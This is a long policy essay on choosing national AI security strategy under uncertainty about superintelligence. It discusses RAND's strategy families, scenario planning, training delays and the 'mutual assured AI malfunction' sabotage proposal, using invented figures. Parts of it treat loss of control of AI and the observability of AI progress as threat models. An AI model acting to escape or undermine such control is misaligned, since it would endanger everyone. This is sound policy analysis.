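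Competition could also end lock-in. A state that refused to update its AI would fall behind one that updated its own, so lock-in is most plausible when there are no serious rivals, as under a singleton. If several powers remain, the arrangement between them might still last, but only while none of them stood to gain enough by breaking it.

These doubts weaken claims that an outcome will last forever more than claims that it will last for centuries. A regime with a 0.1% annual chance of collapse would probably last more than 600 years, which is permanent for everyone alive when it began. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly treat a stable worldwide tyranny as a grave danger even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. An analyst who describes an outcome as locked in should therefore specify a period and estimate the chance of change within it. The same estimate is useful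 before anyone signs a treaty that AI will enforce, because requiring both sides to renew the treaty every ten years would make a mistake much easier to correct.

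## Which distinctions change a security decision

Separating the timing, pathways and outcomes of a singularity gives an analyst many distinctions, most of which do not affect any given decision. For example, an official choosing how heavily to guard a data centre does not need to know whether an emulated brain is the same person as the original. Officials therefore need a way to tell which questions are worth settling first.

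### The reversal test

An analyst can test whether a distinction matters to a decision by reversing the answer to the question it raises, holding all other answers fixed, and checking whether the preferred action changes. If the action stays the same, the distinction does not matter for that decision, though it may matter for other reasons. The analyst has to specify the decision and the available options first, because a distinction that is crucial to one decision can be irrelevant to another.

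The expected pathway to superintelligence affects whether a government should spend money protecting its leading AI models from foreign spies. If the first superintelligences were enhanced people rather than machines, there would be no file to steal, and the money would do more good at clinics. Whether the models are conscious doesn't affect this decision, because the government would want to keep them out of a rival's hands either way. Consciousness would matter if the government were deciding whether companies may delete old models.

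A question can pass the test and still not need a long argument. Suppose that protecting a model costs $2 billion. Protection would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion if a stolen model could give the thief a decisive strategic advantage, and $1 billion if it could not. Knowing the answer could reverse the decision, but protection is worth buying as long as the chance that such an advantage is possible exceeds about 1%. Two advisers who put that chance at 20% and 80% should therefore both recommend protection.

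### RAND's five uncertainties and seven strategies

In September 2026 RAND, an American research organisation that works largely on defence and public policy, published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, sets out the five uncertainties on which RAND thinks the choice of strategy depends:

- **Danger proximity:** how soon AI will become so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits. If that point is close, RAND favours buying time and building defences. If it is far off, the case for faster development is stronger.
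- **Coexistence feasibility:** whether humans and advanced AI can reach a stable balance. If they cannot, governments have reason to restrain or suppress development.
- **Restraint feasibility:** whether people can cooperate to hold AI back. If they cannot, only coercion will restrain it.
- **Decisive strategic advantage:** whether one actor can gain a lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else. If the United States could gain such a lead and keep it, acting alone might be sensible.
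- **Suppression feasibility:** whether technology controls can stop AI programmes at home or abroad. If they cannot, some countries can press ahead while others hold back.

RAND's seven strategies fall into three families. The coexistence family contains Dominance, Co-Development and Preparedness. Under Dominance, the United States leads AI development and suppresses other countries' programmes. Under Co-Development, the United States leads a consortium, including China, whose members pool computing power and monitor one another. Preparedness relies on informal coordination, such as voluntary commitments, independent testing and incident reports, and on the ability to recover from accidents.

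The denial family aims to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. A Moratorium is a verifiable worldwide halt to AI development above agreed thresholds. Under Deterrence, the United States halts its own most advanced work and uses every kind of national power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. Continuity of Society applies if prevention fails and people cannot live alongside AI. The United States would then build scattered, self-sufficient settlements so that some humans survive and keep control over their own lives.

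Acceleration is the only member of the third family. Its supporters think constraining AI is more dangerous than developing it, and they rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe.

The table matches each strategy to the answers that favour it. Some entries follow directly from RAND's definitions, and others are inferences from them. A dash means the answer makes little difference.

| Strategy | Is danger close? | Is coexistence feasible? | Is restraint feasible? | Is a decisive advantage possible? | Is suppression feasible? |
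|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | – | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Co-Development | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Preparedness | Yes | Yes | Only informally | No | No |
| Moratorium | Yes | No | Yes | – | – |
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No | – | Yes |
| Continuity of Society | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Acceleration | No | Yes | – | – | – |

Deterrence suits an official who believes that danger is close, that people cannot coexist with superintelligence, that states will not agree to hold back, and that the United States could suppress foreign programmes. If states would agree to hold back, a Moratorium could achieve the same end without force. If the United States could not suppress foreign programmes, only Continuity of Society would be left. If danger were far off, the official could postpone both a Moratorium and Deterrence. If people could live safely with superintelligence, there would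 be much less reason to prevent it, and the official would choose from the coexistence family instead.

An official who thinks people cannot coexist with superintelligent AI would make the same decision whether or not the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, because a lead in building something people cannot survive is not worth having. Arguments about who is winning the AI race are therefore irrelevant to this official unless they come to believe coexistence is possible.

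Reversing one answer at a time can miss pairs of answers that change the decision only when both are reversed. Suppose another official thinks that danger is close and coexistence feasible, but that restraint will be informal at best and that neither suppression nor a decisive advantage is possible. That official should choose Preparedness. If a decisive advantage were possible but suppression were not, the United States could not stop a rival from gaining the advantage first, so Dominance would be risky. If suppression were possible but a decisive advantage were not, the United States would endure a confrontation for little gain. Neither change alone justifies abandoning Preparedness, but the two together favour Dominance. Five yes-or-no questions have only ten pairs and 32 combinations of answers, so an analyst can check them all by hand.

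RAND recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, which keeps as many of these options open as possible. The government would fund AI safety research, develop ways to observe AI systems and the computers they run on, build technology to verify agreements, and prepare plans for emergencies. Several of these steps would still be useful after most changes in strategy. For example, a system that detects large training runs would help to enforce a Moratorium, let the members of a consortium check on one another, and help a government relying on Deterrence direct its threats.

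Other RAND work has looked for steps of this kind. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compared six possible strategies and identified several "no-regret steps" to begin with. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience, which would benefit even a country that lost the race to develop advanced AI.

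But keeping options open has drawbacks, and some options exclude others. A country that spends three years preparing to suppress China's AI programme will find it harder to invite China into a consortium. If danger is only a year away, a year spent preserving options may use up the time in which a Moratorium could have worked. Freedom of Action is therefore a poor choice under one answer to RAND's first question. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

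### Questions that a singularity hypothesis leaves open

Danger proximity depends mainly on timing, but the date of AGI is only a rough guide to it because AI's abilities are so uneven. RAND's definition of danger proximity also weighs risks against benefits, so two people who agree on every date could still disagree about whether danger is close.

Whether a decisive advantage is possible depends on timing, pathway and outcome. A fast takeoff gives rivals less time to respond, the pathway determines how easily they can copy the leader's work, and the outcome includes who could challenge the leader afterwards. Coexistence with the new minds is mostly a question of outcome, but the pathway also matters because it determines where those minds get their motives.

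How a government could suppress a path to superintelligence depends partly on the technology involved. Restricting chips can stop a machine intelligence project but would do nothing to stop embryo selection. Somebody must also be willing to enforce the restrictions and risk retaliation, and no theory of intelligence can predict whether anyone will be. The proposal to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects depends heavily on this willingness. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

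Restraint is the most political of the five. A singularity hypothesis can imply how dangerous an AI race would be, but not whether Washington and Beijing would trust each other enough to stop. A simple game shows how danger and trust are related. Each of two states either races or holds back, and higher numbers are better for the first state. In the last column, if either state races, there is also a 30% chance of a catastrophe that takes 10 points from each.

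| First state | Second state | First state's result without the risk | First state's result with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −2 |

Without the risk of catastrophe, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. With the risk, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. It should therefore hold back if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. A catastrophe risk above 20% is enough to change the game in this way, but it doesn't give either state that confidence.

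*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race in more detail and finds that adding catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. An analyst who reverses their conclusion about danger should therefore check whether their conclusion about restraint still holds.

Martin and Kelly go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and release advanced AI. If they are right, such audits could supply much of the missing confidence. But the game-theory argument predicts what leaders will do only if they share the model's assumptions about risk. A president who thinks the chance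 of catastrophe is 2% is still playing the first version of the game.

Predd, Baker and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that people need a security architecture to keep rival powers reasonably stable before they can build a world in which humans and AI coexist. On this view, somebody could solve the technical problem of coexistence and still fail because frightened governments left no time to apply the solution.

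### Other ways to plan under uncertainty

#### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, reduce the uncertainties to three. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers combine into eight worlds, each with its own policy:

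| Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider an emergency national project; impose the strictest export controls |
| Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, reassure other countries and slow down for safety |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and strengthen the country against attack |
| Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to improve defences |
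| No | Hard | Yes | Fund long-term research and spread American systems early |
| No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| No | Easy | Yes | Compete to spread systems abroad, perhaps by giving safe versions away |
| No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default abroad |

All three questions pass the reversal test for the emergency project, which Sullivan and Feldman compare to the Manhattan Project. The emergency project appears only in the first row, so changing any one answer removes the main reason for it. If an official gave each required answer a 60% chance and treated the answers as independent, the chance that all three were right would be about 22%. The official might still prepare for that world because its stakes are highest, but would be unwise to assume it.

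An official deciding on American chip export controls needs to know why catching up would be easy for China, which the second question doesn't cover. If China has developed good chips of its own, Sullivan and Feldman think the controls would be almost useless. The controls could still delay China somewhat if it can catch up by stealing models or training its own to imitate them.

The essay also leaves out the question of whether superintelligence would be safe. Sullivan and Feldman say they might add it once superintelligence is clearly within reach. That could be too late for the emergency project, because a government that believed people could not control superintelligence should not hurry to build it. They do suggest an agreement with China to limit development in the first world, but expect it to be fragile because each side could gain by breaking it and neither could easily verify the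 other's compliance.

They advise choosing the most likely world as a base case, then identifying which policies work in several worlds, which are easy to reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. This adds ease of correction to the reversal test. A government can act on a guess if a wrong answer would lead to a mistake it could correct within a month.

#### Riding out the transition

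Some strategists want a policy that works whichever way AI develops. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that no rival expects to gain much from an attack. Under their proposal, the United States would not try to win a race to AGI or slow it down.

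A state that expects to withstand a rival's first AGI has less reason to panic when the rival seems to be ahead. This idea comes from the Cold War. A country whose missiles would all be destroyed in a surprise attack has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Once each superpower had submarines that could survive such an attack, it could wait.

Rideout, the strategy of building better defences, is useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, and whether an American or a Chinese company builds it. But it may not be enough if a decisive advantage is possible, because the holder could by definition overpower every rival, including one with good defences. It also would not help much if the danger came from an AI that its own makers could not control. Rideout is a good strategy for an official who thinks both cases unlikely, and otherwise a useful supplement.

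#### A contest without a finish line

Other writers think the idea of a race to AGI is itself a mistake. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete over many years to put AI to use throughout their economies. *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) also rejects the idea of a single finish line and winner. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

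Adoption could matter more than having the best model. Suppose country A's AI is 30% more useful than country B's, but only a fifth of A's firms use it, compared with three-fifths of firms in B. If B's AI is worth one unit to each firm that uses it, the average gain per firm is 0.26 units in A and 0.6 in B, more than twice as much even though B's AI is worse.

The first country would match its rival only if its AI became three times as useful. That is unlikely if progress levels off or rivals copy each advance within months. It is quite possible if AI speeds up AI research while rivals fall behind, and an early lead might then become decisive. So the sprinters and the marathon runners disagree largely about how fast takeoff will be and how quickly rivals can catch up. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal also treats AI's effect on geopolitics as dependent on how the technology develops, and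 considers superintelligence within three to five years possible.

People also use the race to justify decisions that do not depend on it. A Lawfare article arguing that AI competition has no finish line describes how industry lobbyists cited competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the US. The reversal test suggests that a state law against biased hiring software has roughly the same merits whether or not China is racing, unless somebody can show that the law would slow frontier research.

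### Distinctions that often matter less

#### The exact year

Suppose a government is considering backup controls for its electricity grid that no attacker could reach through a network. They take five years to build, so a project that starts in January 2027 finishes at the end of 2031. The controls would be too late if AI capable of disabling the grid arrived in 2028 or 2030, but ready in time if it arrived in 2040 or 2045. The government therefore needs to estimate whether such AI will arrive before the end of 2031, and does not need to settle whether 2040 or 2045 is the better forecast.

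The best reply is that a later date would let the government wait. Suppose the controls cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage. At an interest rate of 3%, starting five years later would save about $140 million but leave the grid exposed from 2032 to 2036. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of the danger first arriving in those years is below 1.4%. Even if waiting also halved the construction cost, the threshold would rise only to about 6%.

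The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which expects AGI fairly late, gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. If the danger arrives with AGI and that 20% is spread evenly from 2027 to 2039, the chance that the danger arrives between 2032 and 2036 is about 8%. Someone who accepts this forecast should therefore start building now, as should someone who expects AGI a few years earlier.

Much earlier dates do change the plan. Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, unless companies slow down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. The grid controls are still worth their cost if there is more than a 10% chance that the danger arrives after 2031, so he might support them too. But he would also need something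 much faster, and he wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

#### Whether growth becomes infinite

In the earlier growth model, the curve for φ = 1.5 goes to infinity at two years, but that gives an official no reason to change a security decision. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its ability has grown a thousandfold, which takes about 23 months on that curve. The danger would arrive on the same day even if a physical limit stopped growth at a millionfold. With ordinary exponential growth, an ability that doubled every 71 days would also grow a thousandfold in about 23 months.

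The shape of the curve arguably affects how much warning people get. Suppose a government plans to act when AI's ability has grown tenfold. That leaves more than 15 months before the danger arrives if growth is exponential, but less than seven if it is faster than exponential, with φ at 1.5, because most of the growth then comes at the end. A government that sees each doubling take less time than the last should therefore act on a weaker signal.

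#### Brain emulation

If brain emulation cannot come before machine superintelligence, its feasibility has little effect on what a government should guard now. A government that expected AGI around 2030 would protect the same data centres, watch the same chip factories and negotiate with the same companies even if scientists proved that nobody could ever emulate a human brain.

Emulation becomes relevant again if governments halt AI development for long enough. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues propose an international agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In Sandberg's model, emulation had only a 2.4% chance of arriving before then, so it would remain a minor concern under their plan. A halt that lasted until the 2060s would include his median date for emulation, so it would need rules for emulation too. An official who switches from Deterrence to a Moratorium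 should therefore run the tests again, because the choice of strategy can change which distinctions matter.

Even a small chance of a secret emulation project might justify checking who buys thousands of research microscopes, since the check would be cheap, but that chance would not justify taking guards away from AI companies.

### What a delay buys

Many of these strategies involve delaying the danger, but the value of a delay depends entirely on what people need to finish before the danger arrives. A recent decision by Anthropic shows how widely measures of the same delay can differ.

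*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay on 30 November 2026, in a follow-up to a September essay that had called for slower AI development. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that thieves would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

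Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that Anthropic's pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so the later training run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time. The estimate leaves out Anthropic's other measures. According to a comment by Roger Dearnaley under StanislavKrym's post, the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which might slow it down more.

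Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks is a long time to fall behind a competitor, and it gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks before they have a new model to protect. If they need a month to close a serious security gap, the delay achieves its purpose. But a government building new grid controls gains only two or three days, because dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

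Lifland also estimates the effect of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The table compares these delays with the five-year grid project:

| Action | Estimated postponement | Share of a five-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Less than 0.2% |
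| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for AI that automates AI research; 4 weeks for AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | About 1–2% |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months | About 3–8% |
| Superintelligence delayed until 2040 | About 12 years, if it would otherwise arrive in 2028 | More than twice the project |

The figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. Even so, the rows differ by too much for modest errors to change their order.

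How long a country can slow AI development without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this understates the American position, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over research, that computing power could run roughly nine times as many automated researchers, so the United States might slow down for a while and still recover its lead. The argument is much weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips in one project while American companies divide theirs. Parrack considers both objections.

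Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the risks can be very small with the right choices and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead over China, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement.

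American rules might be enough if safety work needs another six months, but they will not be if it needs ten years, and a government that wants the work finished first would then have to negotiate with China. RAND's question about whether coexistence is feasible should therefore include a date. Two officials might both answer yes, but they should choose different strategies if one expects a solution by next summer and the other by 2037.

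## A worked assessment of threats to sabotage rival AI projects

States could threaten to disable a rival's AI projects to stop it from dominating the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Suppose a government must decide whether to rely on such threats as its main protection against a rival's superintelligence, keep them as a last resort, or renounce them.

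Shulman and Armstrong described the underlying problem before the proposal was made, in an abstract on the website for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They discussed Chalmers's suggestion that people might choose not to build dangerous AI, and pointed out that a lead in AI could bring overwhelming military advantage, so an arms race might push states into research they knew to be very dangerous.

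### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built a superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Promises of peaceful use would not help, because Russia, for example, would not trust one from the United States. States would therefore disrupt a threatening project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start one.

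The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens action when the rival has done nothing but research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that critics who judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation are therefore mistaken. The risk of disruption can discourage a project even if its owner would never learn who was responsible.

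Besides threats, they want states to discuss which activities they would not tolerate, respond to those activities in steps that start small, and develop ways to verify what is happening in one another's data centres. The clearest limit they suggest is on fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement. They present MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to build a more stable arrangement.

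In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is a prediction that states will sabotage dangerous projects or deter them by threatening to. The second is a recommendation that states try to make this arrangement work. Evidence for the prediction does not establish the recommendation, because states might sabotage one another as predicted and end up in a nuclear war.

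### What has to be true

Sorted into when, how and what, the main assumptions are:

- **When:** rivals notice the dangerous step early enough to respond.
- **How:** the project depends on large, visible hardware, and losing the hardware would set it back a long way.
- **What:** the project would otherwise give its owner a decisive lead, or the owner would lose control of an AI that endangered everyone.

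Two further assumptions are political. The threatening state must be willing to act, and the other must prefer backing down to fighting.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares MAIM with Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in *TIME* for an international ban on frontier AI development, which participating countries would enforce by destroying illegal data centres if necessary. Both ideas need a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds an AI smarter than people. But under a treaty, everyone would know in advance what was forbidden, whereas under MAIM each state might have a different limit in mind.

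### Testing the assumptions

| Assumption | Slow takeoff | Fast, software-only takeoff | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough warning | Likely, but with no obvious moment to act | Doubtful | Likely if chips are the last requirement; doubtful if neuroscience is |
| Hardware whose loss stops the project | Yes, but spread across the economy | Yes at first, less so as software improves | Yes until the scan is finished |
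| Decisive lead | Unlikely | Plausible | Unlikely while chips are scarce |
| Loss of control that endangers all | Possible, with time to correct mistakes | Most likely here | Less likely if human motives survive copying |

#### A slow takeoff

Rivals have plenty of time to respond if progress slows as AI improves. In the earlier example, where each doubling of research capacity takes 35% longer than the last, a thousandfold improvement takes nearly 14 years. A rival that noticed nothing until AI was 32 times as capable would still have about 11 of those years to respond.

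It is hard to know when to carry out such a threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, predicts that superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps, at different speeds in different fields. No single step would justify an attack, and a rival could deliberately keep its steps small.

A long standoff also leaves more time for mistakes. If each year carried a 2% chance that somebody attacked a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack over 14 years would be about 25%. Sarah Kreps raises a similar worry in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more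 open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. The collection's editors think the answer depends partly on whether competition would discourage the openness that Kreps's argument needs.

#### A fast takeoff in software

Critics have suggested that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, which they consider plenty of time to respond.

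Whether months are enough depends on how late the rival finds out. If each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, as in the earlier fast example, a thousandfold improvement takes about eleven months. A rival that learned of an eightfold improvement as soon as it happened would have 4.4 months left before the thousandfold point. If the news took four months to arrive, it would have 12 days.

A four-month lag is realistic, since METR reported only in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold by mid-July. Spies might do better or worse than invited reviewers.

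The proposed limit on autonomous research is hard to apply for the same reason. AI takes over a company's research gradually, as Anthropic's figures show. A rival would have to decide whether AI doing 40%, 70% or 95% of the research justified sabotage, then estimate the share from outside, even though observing a data centre reveals little about what its chips are doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that he and his co-authors underestimate this difficulty.

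Destroying hardware also delays a project less when software is improving quickly. Suppose a project loses 90% of its chips. To make up the loss, its software must become ten times as efficient, which takes 3.3 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, recovery would take 15 months. If automated research had cut the doubling time to one month, recovery would take just over three. It would probably take longer than that, because the automated researchers need chips too, but the delay could still fall below the six months that Delaney requires for sabotage to count as effective.

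The other assumptions are more plausible in a fast takeoff. A lead of a few months could become very large, and people would have the least time to check what the AI was designing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a country's allies would have reason to worry, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

#### An emulation pathway

A project to scan a human brain would be conspicuous, and rivals could stop it by disrupting it before the scan was complete. Once the scan was complete, the owner could store copies of the file anywhere. But early emulations would need too many chips to give anyone a decisive lead, so threats to sabotage such a project would be feasible but rarely worth the risk.

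If neuroscience is the last obstacle to brain emulation, chips would already be cheap and many emulations could appear suddenly, as in a fast takeoff. A limit on automated AI research alone would not cover the brain scanning that led to them.

### Why the answers cannot be multiplied

The table shows that takeoff speed affects both the chance of a decisive lead and the chance of enough warning. An analyst who estimates these chances separately and multiplies them will get the wrong answer. The following invented figures show why.

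Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.4, and a decisive lead has a probability of 0.5 if takeoff is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Out of 100 possible futures, 40 have a fast takeoff, and 20 of those contain a decisive lead. Six of the 60 with a slow takeoff also contain one. The overall probability of a decisive lead is therefore 0.26.

The probability that takeoff is fast and also brings a decisive lead is 0.20. Multiplying the probability of a fast takeoff (0.4) by the overall probability of a decisive lead (0.26) gives 0.104, about half the correct figure. That method would be correct only if a decisive lead were equally likely at either speed, but here it is five times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one.

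MAIM also depends on warning. Let the chance of enough warning be 0.3 in a fast takeoff and 0.9 in a slow one, and assume that warning and a decisive lead are independent at a given takeoff speed. Enough warning then comes in 66 futures out of 100. Both a decisive lead and enough warning to stop it occur in 11.4 futures, six with fast takeoffs and 5.4 with slow ones. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.26 gives about 17, which is too high this time because states most need warning in fast takeoffs, where they are least likely to get it.

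Changing one figure at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the invented figures | Decisive lead | Decisive lead with enough warning | Share of decisive leads with enough warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 11.4% | 44% |
| Fast takeoff rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | 38% | 13.2% | 35% |
| Decisive lead in a slow takeoff rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 38% | 22.2% | 58% |
| Warning in a fast takeoff rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 26% | 17.4% | 67% |

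A planner who becomes more confident of a fast takeoff should worry more about a decisive lead but expect less from threats of sabotage. The second and third rows both give a 38% chance of a decisive lead, but threats would come in time for about a third of those leads in one row and more than half in the other. The last row suggests that better monitoring may be a better use of money than more research on when takeoff will happen.

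Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China expects this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American development by at least six months. If both happen, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

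Delaney calls the three premises "largely independent", but the calculation does not require independence. Each later figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the figures can be multiplied. Readers could misuse the 60% for Chinese action by applying it to every future, including those in which China fears nothing. Delaney's second figure should also reflect takeoff speed, because China is more likely to have little time to act in the futures where it has most to fear.

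### Criticisms and replies

#### Whether a threat would be believed

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that MAIM could work. Mazarr later summarized their case, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced work happens in a few enormous buildings, with lax security and a fragile supply of chips.

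Each side may be right about a different kind of takeoff. Disrupting very little might be enough to stop one company that has just automated its research. Stopping a whole country's AI progress over a decade would mean attacking much of its economy, and few governments would believe a threat to do that over an ambiguous advance in software.

The threat is harder to believe without a stated threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguity can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, while no visible moment marks a research team's progress from AI-assisted to autonomous work.

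#### Whether a rival would stop

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a threat to destroy an AI programme gives its owner little reason to abandon it, because the programme is lost either way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that finishing is worth 100 to a state, and that stopping and being sabotaged are both worth 0. The state should then continue if it has any chance of escaping sabotage.

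The result changes if stopping brings a reward. If the reward is worth 20, perhaps because the rival stops too, and sabotage leaves the state 10 worse off beyond the loss of the programme, the state should continue only if its chance of escaping sabotage is above 27%. Threats therefore work much better alongside an offer. Delaney makes the related point that China would probably be willing to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, and that the United States would find it easier to back down if China did so.

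Hendrycks and Khoja say that threats are useful even against a state determined to continue, because it would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That may be true, but such a state is already in a conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

#### Whether threats would cause the war they are meant to prevent

The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence causes this fear, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They have a point, since a frightened government could attack a data centre without any doctrine that calls for it. But a doctrine can still make an attack more likely if it leads armed forces to prepare for one and politicians to see it as legitimate. A fair assessment would compare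 the proposal with other policies for the same race.

It also matters whether a decisive lead is possible against a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI could provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, partly because nobody could test either under real conditions. He worries more that AGI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also questions whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the world. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the MAIM proposal as an example of hype about military AI.

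If Fearon is right, preventing domination is a poor reason to make threats, and the only good reason left is the danger of losing control. But a rival that believed otherwise could still attack. Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts do. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He also notes that China might not want to sabotage American AI if it expects to copy the results and put them to better use.

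#### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each continues its own research and improves its intelligence on the other's. Each would also protect its data centres, power grids and other infrastructure well enough that an attacker could expect to gain little and to face retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also depends on resilience.

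*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* assumes gradual and uneven progress, so the plan is most convincing where a decisive lead is least likely. In the invented example, 20 of the 26 decisive leads come from fast takeoffs, in which resilience might fail. But giving up threats would sacrifice less than this suggests, because only six of those 20 would come with enough warning to use them.

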